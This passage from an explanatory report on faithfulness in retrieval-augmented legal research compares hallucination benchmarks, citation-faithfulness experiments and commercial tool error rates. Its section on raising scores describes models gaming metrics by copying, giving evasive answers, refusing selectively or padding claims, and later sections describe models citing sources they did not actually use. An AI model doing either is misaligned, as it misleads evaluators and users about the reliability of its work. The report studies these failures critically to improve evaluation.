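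The pattern has continued. Hobbs and Hinson report that on October 22, 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a lower rate than all of them, at 5.6%. The reason may be that newer models add more inferences and explanations to their summaries, which the task forbids, but the rates alone can't confirm this.

Researchers from Vectara and several universities have also developed FaithJudge, which they describe in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025). It gives the judge examples of hallucinations that people have marked in other summaries of the same article, so the judge knows which mistakes that article invites. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists its results for a number of models. Two of these models also appear on the other leaderboards:

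| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS grounding score (higher is better) | 45.6% | 74.2% |
| Vectara hallucination rate (lower is better) | 5.6% | 7.0% |
| FaithJudge hallucination rate (lower is better) | 11.9% | 6.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is clearly better on two of the leaderboards and slightly worse on the third. The leaderboards use different tasks, documents and judges, so all three could be right. But a firm choosing a model for legal research should not rely on any one of them. A test on its own questions and documents would be more useful, even if much smaller.

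### Raising the score without improving the answer

**Copying.** A system that returns the deposit passage word for word gets a perfect score from any reasonable judge, but the tenant still has to interpret "ordinary wear". Vectara's instructions limit a summary to 20% of the article's length, which prevents a model from copying the whole article but not from copying a few sentences.

An answer can also score 1 by saying little, as "The landlord must return the deposit" does. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* gives the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and learns only that the company "faced challenges". Its judges disqualify such answers, which lowered models' scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. In that version, all three judges had to agree to disqualify an answer, so some evasive answers probably remained.

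A model can lower its hallucination rate on Vectara's benchmark by refusing to summarize some articles, because Vectara leaves refusals out of the rate. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 10 of 100 articles but refuses to summarize five of those ten. Its rate falls from 10% to 5.3% (5 of 95), although none of its summaries has improved. Vectara therefore also publishes the share of articles that each model summarized. Its chart of the best 25 models included only those that summarized at least 95%, a threshold that the model in this example would just meet.

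Refusing to answer is often right, so a score should not automatically penalize it. *Generate but Verify* (Filice, Haramaty and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that predict whether their own answer is faithful, so that they can fall back on something else if it isn't. It adapts the standard measures of precision and recall to this task. Broadly, precision falls when a system accepts unfaithful answers, and recall falls when it discards faithful ones, so a system can't do well on both by refusing everything.

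**Splitting and padding.** The Ragas score depends on how many statements the model splits each sentence into. If it splits the tenant's first claim into three (that the landlord must return the deposit, that there is a deadline, and that the deadline is 30 days), the answer has six statements, and its score under the loose judge rises from 3/4 to 5/6. If the system instead padded the original answer with four trivial supported statements, such as that the passage concerns landlords, the score would rise to 7/8, although the answer would still contain the unsupported claim about owing double. Neither change affects an answer-level rate, but that rate favors short answers.

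The best defense is to measure how much the answer covers as well as how much it gets right. Martin and colleagues combine precision, the share of the answer's claims that the sources support, with recall, the share of a reference answer's claims that the answer includes. Their combined score, F1, is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. If the reference answer to the tenant's question contains the same four claims as the earlier answer, an answer that gives only the deadline has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/4 and an F1 of 0.40.

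The full answer has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.86. Without the unsupported claim about owing double, its precision would be 1 and its recall 3/4, and F1 would again be 0.86. The tenant therefore can't tell from F1 which of the two answers has a source for everything in it. Only precision and recall show the difference here, and Martin and colleagues recommend reporting both alongside F1.

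## Does a supporting citation show that the answer came from that source?

Suppose the answer to the tenant's question cites the deposit section for the 30-day deadline. The model may have learned the deadline in training and cited the section only because it gave the same deadline.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also causally influenced the statement. In their example, someone asks for the capital of Germany, and a model with two documents in its prompt answers "Berlin". One document states that Berlin is the capital, the other that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the answer came from the first document and the model cites it, the citation is correct and faithful. If the answer came from the model's training and it cites the first document because the document agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful.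 If the answer came from training and the model cites the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is neither correct nor faithful.

Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalization for cases where a model answers from memory and attaches a source afterwards. When the source happens to support the answer, the text is identical to that of a faithful answer, so comparing the answer with its source cannot reveal the problem.

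Some systems write the answer first and then search for documents to cite, so their citations can't be faithful. Magesh and colleagues suspected that Westlaw's tool works roughly this way. The experiments below mostly test models that have the documents in their input and write the citations themselves, so their citations could be faithful.

### Planting a phrase in another document

Wallat and colleagues reasoned that irrelevant text added to the prompt should not affect a faithful citation if the answer stays the same. They tested this on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained for RAG. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions with answers in Wikipedia, and the retriever supplied five passages for each. The experiment had four steps:

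1. The model answered a question and cited its sources.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that had a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to a different document.
3. The model answered the question again with the altered document in its prompt.
4. The researchers checked whether it now cited the altered document for that phrase.

When the altered document was chosen at random, the model cited it in 12% of cases. The rate was 55% for documents the model had originally cited for something else, and 57% for documents it had judged relevant but not cited.

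The paper's headline figure, that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, comes from that last condition, which used documents with planted phrases. It therefore doesn't measure how often citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful. The rates also appear to cover only the 63% to 70% of new answers that repeated the original phrase.

### A reproduction with a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, with about 500 questions from each of four collections. Their prompt supplied five passages and required exactly one citation at the end of every sentence. They took four consecutive words from a sentence in the model's answer, added them to the end of a retrieved passage that the sentence did not cite, and ran the model again.

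In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

Khan and Bhuyan also controlled for the possibility that a model would cite the altered passage even without the planted words, by subtracting the rate at which it did so. In the main version of the experiment, this rate is zero by construction, because removing the four words restores the original prompt and the model, run without randomness, repeats its original answer.

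The control matters more when the planted words go into a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. The new answer cites that passage somewhere 79% to 90% of the time, but this doesn't show that the model followed the planted words. Without them, the rate is 100%, because the researchers chose passages that the answer already cited. Counting only citations for the matching sentence gives a rate of 11% to 20%.

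They also ran the main version on three search agents. Other researchers had trained these agents from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. The table shows how often each model moved its citation to the altered passage.

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
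| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents did detectably better than the base model, and R-Search did significantly worse on RAGTruth. This isn't surprising, since an agent earned the same reward whichever passage it cited. The study could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed a small improvement. It also gave every model the same passages, but the agents had learned to run their own searches and might cite differently when they do.

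The rates were much lower on RAGTruth, which uses web text instead of Wikipedia and has longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan couldn't tell which difference was responsible. Any of these rates could be different for statutes and judgments.

### Why 14% and not 57%?

On Natural Questions, Wallat and colleagues report 57%, while Khan and Bhuyan report 14%. Part of the gap arises because Wallat and colleagues counted only answers that repeated the planted words, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every answer. Khan and Bhuyan point out that repetition shows little, because the words appeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody had planted them. If none of the answers that Wallat and colleagues left out cited the altered document, their figure would still be 36% to 40% of all answers, far above 14%.

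The choice of passages may explain more. Wallat and colleagues planted phrases in documents that the model had already judged relevant, while Khan and Bhuyan used any retrieved passage that the sentence didn't cite. With passages unrelated to the question, the two studies found similar rates, 12% and 10.8%.

The citation format differed too. Command R+ could cite several documents for one phrase, so it could add the altered document and keep the original citation. Qwen had to drop one citation to add another. The models and the length of the planted text also differed, and nobody has tested these possible explanations separately.

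### What a moved citation shows

These experiments are weaker evidence that the model answers from memory than the term "post-rationalization" suggests. The words the researchers planted make the altered passage partly support the claim. The cartoon summary mentions the Joker just before "Heath Ledger plays the", so a reader could guess the rest. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing this passage may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They didn't check by hand how often this explanation fits.

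The passage about Ledger still supports the answer better, so moving the citation is a mistake. But the model could have taken the answer from that passage and then chosen the wrong citation by matching words. The result would look the same if it had answered from memory. The move also doesn't prove that the original citation was unfaithful.

The experiments show that a few shared words can determine which passage a model cites, even when a better source is in the prompt. This is a particular risk in law, where several retrieved judgments may contain the words of a claim even though only one is good authority for it.

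Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a similar reliance on matching words in the internal workings of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to start a citation or to end the sentence.

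The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the name in the question also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss could restore over 90% of missing citations by amplifying the components they had identified, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. They suggest that the model may choose a citation by a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. However, they didn't trace how the model produces the answer, and they studied only one model, mostly with a single short document.

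### Changing the fact itself

A more direct test is to change a fact in the retrieved passages and see whether the answer changes. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, looked for a date or other number that appeared in both a model's answer and the passages. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false value and asked the question again. They concluded that the model had used the passages if it gave the false value, and that it had answered from memory if it repeated the original.

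The share of claims from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share generally rose with model size, reaching 13.3% at 14 billion parameters. In the four models with at least three billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. For example, the altered passages gave 1952 as the date of the film *Smokey and the Bandit*, but one model wrote 1977 and cited three passages.

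These rates depend on how implausible the false value is. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, and in 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is sensible, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate. The largest Qwen model often gave the date in the passages but warned that it looked wrong, which is more helpful to a reader than giving either date without a warning.

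The test also requires changing every mention of the fact. In an early version, the researchers left the titles unchanged, so a passage might give the date as 2029 under the heading "2016 Summer Olympics". A model that took 2016 from the heading then appeared to have answered from memory. This error raised the measured rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 8.2% to 18.7%.

A model's answer can follow a document even when the model could have answered from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could state 220 of the tested values without any passages, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of those values. When memory and the passage agree, either might have been enough to produce the answer, and it may not be possible to tell which one did.

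Abbas and colleagues also found that entailment classifiers could not tell whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the passages. They argue that checks of support are bound to fail here, because a model answering from memory picks a source that agrees with its answer. That argument fits ordinary use better than their experiment. They had removed the original value from every passage, so a careful check should have detected the conflict between 1977 and 1952, and missing it was a weakness of the classifiers. In ordinary use, the passage would usually give the right date, and even a perfect check of support would find nothing wrong.

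### Cited documents often do matter

Other experiments suggest that cited documents often do influence the answer. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz, 2026) tested systems that search a network of linked facts. Removing the entries a system had cited changed 68% to 80% of its answers, depending on the system, while removing the same amount of other material at random changed only 31% to 53%. The test had just 25 questions and excluded any that the model could answer from memory, where post-rationalization is most likely.

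The citations were also incomplete. When one system could use only the entries it had originally cited, its accuracy fell from 80% to 28%. In a similar example from *ProvenAI* (2026), a model correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and it cited exactly the two documents it should have. Removing one of those two had little effect, but removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations.

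### What does the reader need?

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish sources that support a statement from sources that helped cause it. They focus mainly on training data, but note that one can also ask whether an answer would have been different without a particular document in the prompt. They recommend supporting sources for answering questions and checking facts, and both kinds for legal drafting. A lawyer drafting a rental contract needs to show that it complies with local law, but would also want to know if the model had borrowed clauses from another state's contracts.

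A supporting citation is enough for a tenant who reads the cited section, provided that the section is current and applies to the tenancy. The landlord has 30 days because the statute sets that deadline, regardless of where the model learned the number. If the case goes to court, the tenant will need the statute and won't need to explain how the model found it.

Many readers won't open the source. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* that these readers should be able to judge an answer by the credibility of its sources instead of trusting the model blindly, and that this requires the model to have actually used the sources it cites. But a model can use a reliable document and still misread it. A guarantee that the document supports the claim would therefore be more useful to a reader than a guarantee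 that the model used the document.

Causal use matters more to whoever maintains the system, because it helps predict what will happen when the documents change. A model that answers from memory may correctly give the deadline as 30 days and cite the section that sets it. If an amendment then shortens the deadline to 21 days, the model may still answer 30 and cite the new section, making the citation misgrounded. The operator could not have learned whether the model would follow the new text by checking that the old section supported the original answer.

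The operator can find out in advance by changing the deadline from 30 to 21 in a test copy of the index and asking the question again. The change has to cover every passage and heading that gives the deadline, or the model may read the old number elsewhere.

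## How often do legal research systems make unsupported claims?

A law firm usually can't run this experiment on a research tool it subscribes to, because the vendor controls the index. The firm has to rely on published studies, which report error rates ranging from about 1% of claims to nearly half of all answers. The rates vary because some systems are much better than others and because the studies count different things as errors.

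### Commercial tools in 2024

In the spring of 2024, Magesh and colleagues ran the first systematic test of commercial legal research tools, using 202 questions about US law. Eighty were general research questions, including some from a bar exam course, and 70 had answers that depended on the jurisdiction or the date. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a mistake about the law. The researchers registered the questions before running them, so that they could not keep only the ones the tools got wrong.

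They pasted each question into the tools' chat windows and graded the answers by hand. A fourth person, who had only the written instructions, regraded 48 of the answers and gave the same verdict on 85% of them (a kappa of 0.77). An answer counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or cited nothing.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
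|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often, on just over one question in six, but Ask Practical Law AI answered far fewer questions. It searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's lawyers, not statutes or judgments. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rate was about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw's tool and 46% for Ask Practical Law AI.

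Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. One false statement was enough to fail an answer, so longer answers had more chances to fail. All three tools still hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval.

Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool, so the first version of the study covered only the company's more limited product. The company granted access after the results came out, and Westlaw's tool hallucinated about twice as often as the other two tools.

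Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, and they caution that their rates do not estimate how often the tools hallucinate in everyday use. Only the vendors know what lawyers ask. The researchers set out to test the vendors' claims that retrieval had eliminated or nearly eliminated hallucinations, and failures on a sixth to a third of hard questions are enough to refute those claims. The sample is too small for fine comparisons, since chance could move the 17% figures by about five points in either direction.

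### Why the tools went wrong

The tools listed the documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could look for likely causes of each hallucination. The table shows how often each cause contributed. The columns add up to more than 100% because an answer could have several causes.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
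| Authority that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Poor retrieval often came from searching for the words of a question instead of the legal issue behind it. When asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the issue was negligence. Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term, to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases.

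Lexis+ AI, for example, answered a question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule with an inapplicable case about deadlines in tax court.

Reasoning errors come closest to unfaithfulness, because the tool had usually found something relevant and then misread it. For instance, Westlaw's tool reported that a federal appeals court had recognized a sentencing statute as unconstitutional, when the court had rejected the defendant's argument that it was. Multiplying the share of hallucinations that involved reasoning errors by the overall hallucination rate suggests that these errors affected about 20% of all questions for Westlaw's tool, 8% for Ask Practical Law AI and 5% for Lexis+ AI. These figures are rough because the researchers could see which documents a tool had retrieved but not which passages it had given to the model. Some apparent misreadings may have happened because the model never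 received the crucial paragraph.

One incorrect answer from Ask Practical Law AI stated that people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit. The article it cited explained that the Fifth Circuit had held the federal ban unconstitutional in *United States v. Rahimi*. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, a few weeks after the tests, so the same answer would now be correct but would still contradict the article.

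### Later tests of commercial products

Newer tests cover different products or different tasks, so they do not show whether the 2024 rates have fallen. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 questions from US law firms without knowing which product each answer came from. The products were ChatGPT and the legal research tools Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. A group of lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI.

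The legal products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. All four scored higher than the lawyers, though Vals AI suspects that the lawyers lost points for giving shorter answers. The percentages are shares of the available points, and a response with minor legal or factual errors still earned two of the three points for accuracy. A system could therefore score 80% with errors in many more than a fifth of its answers.

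Graders scored citations separately, checking whether the sources existed, supported the answer and remained good law, and whether they included the ones the law firms expected. The legal products averaged six points more than ChatGPT on citations. ChatGPT, which searches the web, did better only on questions that needed the latest information. It sometimes reported that it could not find a law or judgment and then answered from memory, and graders gave partial credit for some of these answers. The claims it made from memory would have lowered a faithfulness score.

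Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters had a product in the published results. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Vendors with poor results have more reason to withdraw, so the published scores may overstate how well the industry's products perform.

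*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested specialized tools from Westlaw and Lexis+ AI that survey the law of all 50 states. The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance and compared the answers with a report by lawyers at the US Department of Labor. Westlaw's tool was right on 58% of the questions and Lexis+ AI's on 64%.

The two tools failed in opposite ways. Westlaw's tool wrongly answered yes 596 times, and only half of its yes answers were right. Lexis+ AI wrongly answered yes 97 times but found only 29% of the laws that the report listed. For example, one question asked which states may deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits. Westlaw's tool included Alaska and cited unrelated sections of Alaska's code, while Lexis+ AI left out Alabama, whose statute allows the deduction. A lawyer who looks up the Alaska sections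 will notice the error, but nothing in Lexis+ AI's answer would lead a lawyer to look up Alabama.

These scores may be too low. Afane and colleagues found that the government's lawyers had missed some laws, including self-employment programs in five states. When they corrected the answer key for a third tool, STARA, its accuracy rose from 83% to 92%. They did not make such corrections for the commercial tools, so some of Westlaw's 596 errors may have been correct answers. Some of the researchers had helped to build STARA. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters per query, so the team had to cut most of the background that the other tools received.

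Individual users also report problems. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes asking the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense. In this lawyer's experience, the answer sounds reasonable but misstates the case it cites. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings by someone who admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Such reports show that the problem persists in current products, but not how often it occurs.

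### Claims and answers under the GDPR and a civil code

Rates per claim are available only for systems that researchers build themselves, not for commercial products. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, analyzed eight such systems, using the answers from their earlier benchmark. Each system combined one of four language models with a retriever that matches either words or meaning. The systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. The table shows the average share of an answer's claims that were hallucinated, and the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim.

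| Retriever and model | GDPR claims | GDPR answers | Civil code claims | Civil code answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, Llama 3 8B | 4.6% | 29.5% | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| Words, Mixtral 8x7B | 3.4% | 20.1% | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| Words, GPT-4 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 4.1% | 15.5% |
| Words, GPT-5 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| Meaning, Llama 3 8B | 9.5% | 48.3% | 11.2% | 32.1% |
| Meaning, Mixtral 8x7B | 4.7% | 21.5% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
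| Meaning, GPT-4 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Meaning, GPT-5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 4.9% | 22.0% |

These rates leave out many unsupported claims. The claim-level figures match those in the benchmark, where Das and colleagues counted a claim as hallucinated only if neither the retrieved passages nor the reference answer implied it. When GPT-5 answered the GDPR questions using the meaning-based retriever, the passages did not support 14.3% of its claims, but only 5.6% counted as hallucinations.

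With the word-based retriever, GPT-5 averaged about 18 claims per GDPR answer, and 1.5% of those claims were hallucinated. At least one hallucinated claim appeared in 20.1% of its answers, compared with the roughly 24% expected if errors were independent. Mixtral's rate per claim was more than twice as high, but the same share of its answers contained a hallucination because each had only about ten claims.

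Across all its answers, GPT-5 made 51 hallucinated claims out of roughly 2,670, or 1.9%. If the errors were independent and the answers equally long, about 29% of answers would contain an error, but only 20.1% did. The errors therefore clustered to some extent, and half of the 30 flawed answers contained more than one. The 24% predicted from the 1.5% rate makes the errors look almost independent because that rate gives short and long answers equal weight.

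Across all eight systems, about 61% of the flawed answers had exactly one hallucinated claim. Most of such an answer is usable, but a lawyer has to check every claim to find the bad one. Answers with many hallucinated claims were rare, though GPT-5 with the meaning-based retriever wrote one with eight and another with nine.

Das and colleagues also report "strict" rates, which they describe as counting only contradicted claims. For GPT-5 with the word-based retriever on the civil code, the strict rate was 6.1% of claims and the ordinary rate 1.2%, which would be impossible if the strict rate counted only a subset of the hallucinated claims. Under the benchmark's definitions, the ordinary rate excludes any claim that a retrieved passage implies, even if another passage or the reference answer contradicts it. The strict rate may include such claims, which could account for the difference, but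 neither paper explains it.

The strict rates also depend on software that is poor at recognizing contradictions, so they are weak evidence of how often these systems contradict the law. In the benchmark, a legal expert labeled 453 claims about the GDPR and found seven that contradicted the sources. The software caught one of the seven and raised about 37 false alarms. On the civil code, it caught eight of 24 contradictions and raised 25 false alarms.

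### GPT-4 against GPT-5

In the table, GPT-5 does better than GPT-4 with the word-based retriever and worse with the other. Das and colleagues then tried 142 new questions that a legal expert wrote, half on each body of law. This time, GPT-4 had the lower rate with both retrievers on both sets of questions.

| Answers with a hallucinated claim | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, words | 18.3% | 22.5% |
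| GDPR, meaning | 4.2% | 18.3% |
| Civil code, words | 9.9% | 33.8% |
| Civil code, meaning | 8.5% | 25.4% |

Das and colleagues conclude that the new questions reproduce the main trends, and the much smaller Llama model did remain the weakest overall. But the rate for the system that had looked best, GPT-5 with the word-based retriever, rose from 8.3% of answers to 33.8% on the civil code. The researchers still consider GPT-5 less prone to severe errors because its strict rates were mostly lower, but that judgment depends on the software's doubtful ability to detect contradictions.

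A firm choosing between the two models would therefore have reached opposite conclusions depending on which set of questions it used, although both sets cover the same laws. GPT-4 did better relative to GPT-5 on the expert's questions, even though it had written the original questions and reference answers, which might have given it an advantage on the original set. Each half of the new set has only 71 questions, so the small differences may be due to chance, but the difference between 9.9% and 33.8% probably isn't.

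Each question in the original set is written as if by a citizen, a civil officer or a legal expert. In 12 of the 16 combinations of system and law, the system failed less often on the citizens' questions than on the legal experts', perhaps because the citizens' questions mostly asked for simple facts. Das and colleagues nevertheless conclude that questions from non-experts are particularly challenging, and two systems did fail on over 70% of the citizens' questions about the civil code.

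### Questions that contain a mistake

One question in the study was how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments and safeguards to a public registry, but the GDPR has no such requirement. A faithful system should say so, or at least say that the retrieved articles don't mention a registry. Many systems instead explained the nonexistent procedure.

This is a hard test of faithfulness because the retrieved passages rarely contradict the premise. An article about assessments will describe what companies must do but won't list the registries they don't have to use. The model has to detect that something is missing, as a checker for omissions does.

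The original set had only 13 false-premise questions, and GPT-5 with the word-based retriever answered all of them without hallucinated claims. The expert's set had more, and the same system failed on 30.8% of those about the GDPR and 32.3% of those about the civil code. The six systems in this second test failed on between 11.5% and 53.9% of the false-premise questions about the GDPR, and all six did worse on these than on general research or factual questions. Only two of the six did worse on false-premise questions when the subject was the civil code.

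Magesh and colleagues found that the commercial tools were more accurate on false-premise questions than on any other kind. In one, the user asked for a case showing that government negligence can violate the right to due process. Lexis+ AI correctly replied that negligence cannot do so but intentional interference can, and supported both points with case law.

Part of the difference comes from the grading. For these questions alone, Magesh and colleagues counted a refusal as correct if the response included a statement that the tool had found no relevant sources. Ask Practical Law AI refused to answer most of them. The study also had only 22 such questions, which covered different law and tested different systems, so the results don't show that commercial tools are generally better at correcting mistakes.

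One Vals AI question accidentally tested the same ability by naming the wrong jurisdiction. The team noticed the mistake only after grading had begun. The lawyers and three of the four AI products had spotted it and answered under the right law.

The ability to correct a mistaken premise matters most for people without a lawyer, who often describe their problem in everyday terms or start from a popular misconception. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that the most worrying outcome, and probably the most likely, is that a model builds its answer on the user's mistake. For example, a tenant may ask how to claim triple their deposit, believing that every landlord who returns a deposit late owes that much. The model should first explain that the law may not provide for this.

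### Canadian case law

Zhao and colleagues tested how much better answers become when a system has the right documents. Their benchmark contains 532 questions about Canadian law, which a language model wrote from real court decisions, imitating lay people and legal professionals. Law students and a paralegal wrote the reference answers. Three models answered each question twice, first with passages from decisions that the human experts had relied on, and then with whatever their own retriever had found.

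A claim was grounded if at least one passage supported it, and accurate if the reference answer implied it. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged both.

| Model | Grounded, given documents | Grounded, retrieved documents | Accurate, given documents | Accurate, retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% | 77% | 58% | 43% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 80% | 74% | 63% | 49% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 75% | 71% | 58% | 42% |

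Giving the models the right documents raised accuracy by 14 to 16 percentage points but groundedness by only 2 to 5. Better retrieval thus brought the answers closer to the experts' but did not make them much more faithful to their sources.

Qwen's answers averaged almost 15,000 characters, while the reference answers averaged under 4,000, so most of the extra material could not match. Zhao and colleagues inspected 25 of Qwen's claims that the reference answers did not imply, and found that 80% were irrelevant or too detailed and only 8% were hallucinations. The accuracy figures therefore do not mean that half of the claims misstated the law.

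The groundedness figures also overstate the problem. The prompt required every answer to begin by restating the issue and end with a conclusion. The judge often marked these sentences as unsupported because no single passage contained them. One rejected claim said only that the question concerned a part-time employee who had quit after a cut in hours.

Zhao and colleagues checked 25 rejected claims from each of two models by hand. About 58% of the claims Gemma wrote from given documents were hallucinations, as were 40% of those Gemini wrote from retrieved documents. For example, Gemma presented a minority opinion in *Vavilov*, a Supreme Court of Canada decision, as binding law. Gemini attributed a British Columbia judgment to the courts of Yukon, the territory the user had asked about.

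The paper's lower estimate of 8% is the share of claims that were unsupported multiplied by the share of those that were real hallucinations. It appears to combine figures from two models, Gemma's 20% for the first share and 40% from Gemini's sample for the second. Using each model's own figures gives about 9% for Gemini (40% of 23%) and 12% for Gemma (58% of 20%). Gemini's sample had only 25 claims, so its figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 14%.

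The upper estimate of 29% is the share of Qwen's claims that the judge marked as unsupported when Qwen used retrieved documents. This figure counts all of those claims as hallucinations, though the other two samples suggest that only about half would be. The range from 8% to 29% therefore combines different models and assumptions, and does not measure the uncertainty about any one system.

Both ends of the range could be too low, because the researchers inspected only claims that the judge had rejected. They would have missed any claims that the judge accepted but the passages did not support.

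### Why the rates cannot be compared

The number of errors in the tenant's answer depends on how an error is defined. The 30-day claim is supported but false, because the deadline has since been shortened to 21 days. The claim about owing double is true but unsupported. The other two claims are supported and true. A reference answer states the current law on all four points.

| Study | What it would count | Rate for this answer |
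|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | The whole answer, because one claim is false | 100% |
| Das and colleagues | No claims, because the passage or the reference answer implies each one | 0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | The claim about owing double, because the passage does not support it | 25% |

The rates also have different denominators. Magesh and colleagues divided by all questions, including those a tool refused to answer, so a tool could lower its hallucination rate by refusing more often. Das and colleagues' rate of 20.1% for answers about the GDPR is close to the 17% for Lexis+ AI by coincidence, since only the Lexis+ AI figure includes false claims that follow from the retrieved text.

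The results also depend on how the questions are chosen. Magesh and colleagues looked for issues on which courts disagree or the law has changed. The questions about the GDPR and the civil code came from the text of those laws, so the answer was always in a small collection. Only three of those 317 questions depended on jurisdiction or time. Zhao and colleagues started from individual judgments and largely ignored whether a decision was recent or binding.

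The same model can score very differently in two studies of faithfulness. Sha, Sivanesan and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical-Role-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 30 Indian judgments and report that 97% to 98% of its claims were supported. In the other study, which used Canadian case law, the figure was 77%. The Indian study used the same 25 questions for each judgment, many of them about facts such as the names of the parties. Its prompt gave the model a set reply to use when the passages contained no answer. A language model did all the grading, so nobody knows how many of the accepted claims a lawyer would have rejected.

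*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a common standard. An evaluator would check whether the authority behind each important claim justifies it for the relevant place, date, court and stage of the proceedings. The tenant's 30-day claim would fail because its source is out of date, and the claim about owing double would fail because the answer gives no source for it. Applying this standard would take a lot of expert work, since every claim requires legal knowledge to check. Magesh and colleagues needed lawyers to grade 202 questions, and Zhao and colleagues' experts spent over an hour per question checking only whether retrieved documents were relevant.

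## Why do models depart from the documents they are given, and what reduces it?

Magesh and colleagues traced the hallucinations of commercial legal tools to both poor retrieval and reasoning errors. If the retriever never finds a section, even a better model can't quote it. A model can also misread a good passage, which better search does little to fix, or it may answer from memory even though the passage in its prompt gives a different answer. Developers have to treat these causes separately, and nearly every remedy also makes the system leave out some true claims.

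### Retrieval from the wrong document

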